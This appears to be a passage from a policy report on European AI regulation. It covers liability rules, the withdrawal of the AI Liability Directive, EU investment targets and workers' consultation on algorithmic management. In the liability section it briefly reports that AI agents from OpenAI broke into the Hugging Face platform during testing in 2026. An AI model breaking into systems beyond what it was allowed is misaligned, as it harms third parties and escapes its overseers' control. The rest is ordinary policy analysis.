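In practice the cyclist would probably turn first to the car's motor insurance, which EU law makes compulsory, and the insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Most other AI systems have no such cover, so it was sensible of the Committee to ask the Commission to examine the insurability of AI "as a priority". A right to compensation is worth little if the company at fault cannot pay. But insurers set premiums by estimating how often harm occurs and how much it costs, which is hard for a new system that keeps changing.

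The Commission later considered strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance, but left the matter to a future review. The 2024 directive doesn't require manufacturers to take out insurance either.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The 2024 product liability directive compensates individuals for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to private property and for the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a customer whose AI agent wasted their savings. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan makes its clients bear such losses.

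In September 2022 the Commission had therefore proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims under national rules that require proof of fault. According to EUbusiness, it would have covered claims against anyone whose fault influenced the AI system, and any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, could have presumed that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. For instance, a job applicant rejected by biased recruitment software could have used these rules against the employer.

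The Committee supported the proposal in January 2023. In *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, it welcomed the balance between victims and developers but asked for clearer definitions, because companies and judges might interpret the rules differently. It also wanted a network of bodies to settle disputes out of court, close monitoring of insurance for AI, and a review after three years. The Committee accepted a law that would still have required victims to show fault, which was much weaker than the standard liability in the annex.

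The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The industry federation Insurance Europe had called for withdrawal, arguing that the proposal would create legal uncertainty and discourage new technology, and that the EU should first see how the new product liability rules worked. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025. National law now governs claims based on fault, according to Baker McKenzie.

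The withdrawal also left unresolved the Committee's 2018 request (paragraphs 1.9 and 5.6) for a clear legal framework to make public authorities fully accountable when they use technology to choose contractors, manage waiting lists or recruit staff. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before using them, but it does not entitle citizens to compensation, which again depends on national law.

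Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the Council's reluctance for the withdrawal and said the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, considered the AI Act sufficient, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, had pointed out that fines punish companies without compensating victims.

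Benifei's objection is convincing, because the AI Act was never meant to compensate people for damage. The insurers' advice to wait is more reasonable, since nobody has yet used the 2024 directive in court. But waiting for cases under the directive will reveal nothing about harm it doesn't cover, such as discrimination or lost money.

Harm during testing is another such case, and is part of the current dispute, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In the summer of 2026, agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the 2024 directive, which compensates only individuals. A person harmed by an unreleased model would probably have no claim either. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants a liability law that also covers development and testing. The Committee's annex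 had warned against "negligent testing of risky technologies" in 2019, but in reference to cars.

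## Investment, access to AI and the say of workers

The Committee and the European Commission both wanted more AI in Europe as well as rules for it. The Commission's 2018 strategy quoted estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that private investors in North America put EUR 12.1–18.6 billion into AI in 2016. Asian investors spent EUR 6.5–9.7 billion, and Europeans only about EUR 2.4–3.2 billion. Investment caused little argument within the Committee, but years later its members disagreed over another subject of both opinions, the say of workers when their employer introduces AI.

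### The Commission's targets

Companies and public bodies in the EU spent an estimated EUR 4–5 billion on AI research and development in 2017. The Commission wanted at least EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020, and then more than EUR 20 billion a year over the following decade. The two figures look alike, but the first is a total for three years. It was to come from three sources:

- Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, would provide about EUR 1.5 billion in 2018–2020.
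- Existing partnerships between the EU and industry, for example in robotics and big data, would bring in another EUR 2.5 billion.
- Member states and other companies would have to find the remaining EUR 16 billion or so.

The Commission assumed that the others would make "similar investment efforts". Its own spending was to rise by about 70%, and the same rise overall would take annual investment from EUR 4–5 billion in 2017 to roughly EUR 7–8.5 billion, enough to meet the target. But the Commission controlled only EUR 1.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total. It did not explain how annual investment would almost triple after 2020, and it added that the target did not pre-empt any decision on the EU's next long-term budget.

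The starting figure, for 2017, was a rough estimate. The Commission had spent about 13% of its research budget for information and communication technology on AI since 2014, and it assumed that governments and companies spent a similar share of theirs. If companies spent half or twice that share, the estimate was off by billions of euros.

### Lasting funds and wider access

In the 2018 opinion (paragraphs 3.1 to 3.9), the EESC replied that the EU would have to coordinate all European and national funding to compete with China and the United States. It wanted research funding to move quickly from experiments to a permanent structure, and research centres in different member states to form a European network. Permanent funding makes particular sense for research, because a laboratory with a three-year grant can buy equipment but can hardly offer anyone a long-term job.

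Two of the sums the Committee discussed were for innovation in general, not specifically for AI. The European Innovation Council, a new EU funding scheme, had EUR 2.7 billion for a pilot phase that would support 1,000 potential breakthroughs and 3,000 feasibility studies. The Commission expected many of these projects to involve AI. VentureEU, a venture capital programme for innovative companies, had EUR 2.1 billion. Adding both sums to the EUR 1.5 billion from Horizon 2020 would make the EU's contribution to AI look about four times as large as it was.

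The Committee also advised the EU to build on its strength in automation and robotics. At the time, Europe made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. The EU had no such lead in the large AI models that soon attracted most of the attention. The EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), the record of a plenary debate, includes a count of 61 notable AI models from institutions in the United States, 21 from the EU and 15 from China.

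The Commission had promised to bring AI to all potential users, especially small and medium-sized companies. In 2017 only 10% of such companies analysed big data, compared with 25% of large companies. The Committee wanted the same access for farmers, cooperatives, social enterprises, sole traders and associations of consumers and of older people. A farmers' cooperative could, for example, pool its members' harvest data and buy a shared forecasting system, but it would need funding schemes and advice centres that accept cooperatives.

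In paragraph 1.4 the Committee added that the EU should not sacrifice its values and principles for global competitiveness. The Commission saw less conflict between the two because it expected those values to give Europe a "competitive edge". The Committee's warning was more realistic. Strict rules on personal data, for example, can win customers' trust but also deprive developers of training data.

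### What became of the money

The European Court of Auditors audited the EU's AI investment in 2024. It found that the Commission had raised its research spending on AI but had not attracted much more private money with it. The investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and the EU had not updated its targets since 2018. The Commission never controlled most of the planned money, so the Committee was right to insist on coordination.

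The Commission and the member states had tried to coordinate their spending through a joint plan in December 2018. The Committee welcomed the plan in May 2019 by 210 votes to two, with one abstention. The EESC's opinion *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asked for "more user-friendly" funding practices and for rules that encourage companies to take risks. It also warned against hampering innovation with "overly detailed rules and requirements", wording the Employers' Group could have used in its later campaign against new workplace law.

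In 2025 the Commission published another strategy, called Apply AI, to spread the technology in industry and public services. The EESC's *Apply AI Strategy* (2026) asked for "predictable, long-term and accessible funding" in the EU budget for 2028–2034. This is close to what the Committee wanted in 2018, and again it named no sum. It also called for simpler access to funding for small companies, more investment in cloud computing and networks, and more detail on how farmers could overcome their difficulties in adopting AI. The text does not mention cooperatives or social enterprises, which featured prominently in the 2018 opinion.

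Companies have adopted AI quickly. According to Eurostat figures in the record of the 2025 debate, 8% of all EU enterprises and 30.4% of large ones used it in 2023. In an EU survey published in October 2026, 42% of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" said they used AI or algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or assesses work). The survey question was broader than Eurostat's, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports the survey and adds that 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

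### What the Committee wanted for workers

In its 2018 strategy, the Commission promised that "no one is left behind", mainly through education and training. It also invited European employers' organisations and trade unions to include AI in their joint work programmes. They did so, and in 2020 signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that covers skills, working hours, surveillance and human control of AI.

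The Committee had something closer to the workplace in mind. Its demands are easiest to follow in an imaginary warehouse whose managers want software to assign orders to staff and rank them by speed, along with robots to carry the goods:

1. Before introducing the system, the managers inform and consult the staff and their representatives. The 2019 opinion asks for this whenever AI is likely to change how a company organises, supervises, evaluates or recruits workers (paragraphs 1.6 and 4.1.3).
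2. They try it in stages, perhaps in one hall first, so that the staff can get used to it and the company can correct mistakes (2018 opinion, paragraph 4.12).
3. The staff can find out what the ranking depends on. In paragraph 4.6.3 of the 2019 opinion, the EESC wanted such systems to be explainable and "their parameters must be known".
4. Everyone who works beside the robots learns to stop them in an emergency, which the Committee called the "emergency brake principle".

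The Committee also warned of unlimited surveillance and of employers who collect health data or pass personal data to third parties. It pointed to an existing international standard, ISO/TS 15066, on how to design workspaces that people share with robots and reduce the risks.

The Committee asked the European Commission for a thorough study of the jobs that AI would replace or profoundly change. It was thinking especially of workers late in their careers but still far from retirement, who viewed the changes with distrust and fear. It wanted the results to inform talks between employers and workers about companies' aims and how they organise their processes.

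Salis-Madinier's 2018 companion opinion on AI and work gives the main reason for these demands. According to Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI* (2018), the Committee feared that people would become subordinate to machines. Where software assigns the tasks, as in the warehouse, consultation is the staff's main chance to influence the system. The EESC therefore wanted the existing rules on informing and consulting workers to be applied and strengthened. It also supported a European transition fund to help manage the digital transformation in a socially responsible way.

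### Informing and consulting

An employer informs workers by telling them what it will do. It consults them by also hearing and discussing their views before it makes the final decision. If the warehouse managers announce on Friday that the ranking software will start on Monday, they have informed the staff but not consulted them. Collective bargaining goes further than consultation because it aims at an agreement that binds both sides.

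The Committee nearly always asked for both information and consultation. EU law provides for them in different places:

| Law | Whom it covers | Duty towards workers' representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2002/14/EC | Companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, as each country chooses | Inform and consult on decisions likely to change work organisation or contracts substantially |
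| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers that use high-risk AI at work, from 2 December 2027 | Inform before using the system |
| Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps | Inform and consult on automated monitoring and decision-making |

Under the AI Act, the employer must inform both the affected workers and their representatives. The Act adds no duty to consult, so that duty still has to come from the older directive. Ranking software would probably count as high-risk because it monitors and evaluates workers, but staff at a company with 15 employees would only have a right to be informed.

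### The split of January 2025

The Committee had been almost unanimous in 2018 and 2019. On 22 January 2025 it debated a new opinion on "pro-worker AI", again with Salis-Madinier as rapporteur. Twenty-two members, including Gonçalo Lobo Xavier, co-rapporteur of the 2018 opinion, tabled a complete alternative text, called a counter-opinion. The plenary rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and then adopted Salis-Madinier's text by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions.

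The two sides agreed on more than these figures suggest. The counter-opinion also supports the human-in-command approach, training and social dialogue, and it accepts that workers worry about stress, monitoring and loss of autonomy. They disagreed mainly about whether existing law is enough.

According to EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, the majority wanted a new EU legal instrument on the use of AI at work. It would extend rules from the Platform Work Directive to all workers and strengthen the 2002 directive for high-risk systems. Workers' representatives would also receive the data protection risk assessments that employers already have to make. In the debate, Sophia Reisecker denied that regulation held back innovation and blamed a lack of investment. She also complained that the employers praised social dialogue without showing how it would work in practice.

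The employers replied that the AI Act, the GDPR and the laws on health and safety, equality and consultation already covered the problems. Isabel Yglesias, who presented the counter-opinion, saw no legislative gaps and cited 116 legal instruments. That figure is weak evidence because it covers the EU's whole digital agenda, including rules on cybersecurity. A better argument in the counter-opinion is that changing the framework before companies have implemented it would discourage investment. Mira-Maria Danisman added that there was little solid data on AI in EU workplaces, particularly in small companies.

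The counter-opinion also quotes an OECD survey in which about 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said that AI had improved their performance, while 8% said it had made it worse. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by the EU agency Eurofound that links algorithmic monitoring to strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. These findings can both be true because AI tools differ in what they do, from drafting a clerk's letters to timing a warehouse worker. Most of the dispute is over tools that monitor workers.

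On the legal question, the majority had the better case. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that the AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI, and that an employer can obey the GDPR while setting unreasonable targets. If a supermarket plans its shifts with software that follows fixed rules written entirely by programmers, the AI Act would probably not apply, and neither would the Platform Work Directive. A large enough supermarket may have to consult its staff about introducing the software, but a cashier who always gets the late shift may never learn why. Waiting to see how the AI Act works would not help this cashier, and workers the Act does cover now have to wait longer because of the postponement to December 2027.

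### Towards a law on algorithmic management

A year after the split, nobody voted against the Committee's opinion on Apply AI, which calls for "an EU framework to ensure transparency and accountability in algorithmic management" and, in the same paragraph, for "company-level flexibility". A framework can be a law or only guidance, which may be why both sides could accept the wording. The EESC Employers' Group's *Shaping Europe's Competitiveness with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still presents AI mainly as an opportunity, but accepts that companies must mitigate its risks and involve "relevant partners".

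In March 2026 the EESC (2026) adopted a more detailed opinion on working conditions, with Nicoletta Merlo as rapporteur. The Committee wanted workers to be able to understand and challenge decisions that affect their careers, and it called for firm restrictions on biometric surveillance and emotion tracking. It also argued that stress from constant monitoring already falls under employers' health and safety duties. The employers' view of existing law is correct on that point, but a general duty to prevent harm does not specify how much monitoring is too much.

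Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions about their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Some countries were not ready, and two days before the deadline Human Rights Watch urged member states in *EU* (2026) to adopt the necessary laws.

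For other workers, the Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii* (2026) lists telework and the right to disconnect among the other main subjects. At the end of November, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on it.

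Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require risk assessments before and during the use of a system, ban intrusive surveillance and oblige employers to suspend harmful systems. They consider consultation shortly before installation insufficient and want collective bargaining to cover the design of systems too. They argue that this need not reduce productivity, citing an OECD experiment in three German firms where consulting workers preserved the gains from the technology and improved job quality. Three firms in a country with a long tradition of works councils are a narrow basis for a European law, but the result counts against the fear that consultation necessarily slows companies down.

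According to the counter-opinion, the Commission should not use the Platform Work Directive's chapter on algorithmic management as a blueprint, because most companies are not digital platforms. This objection is fair for a bakery with ten employees that plans shifts with software, but much weaker for a warehouse where software assigns every task, because the warehouse manages its staff much as a delivery app does.
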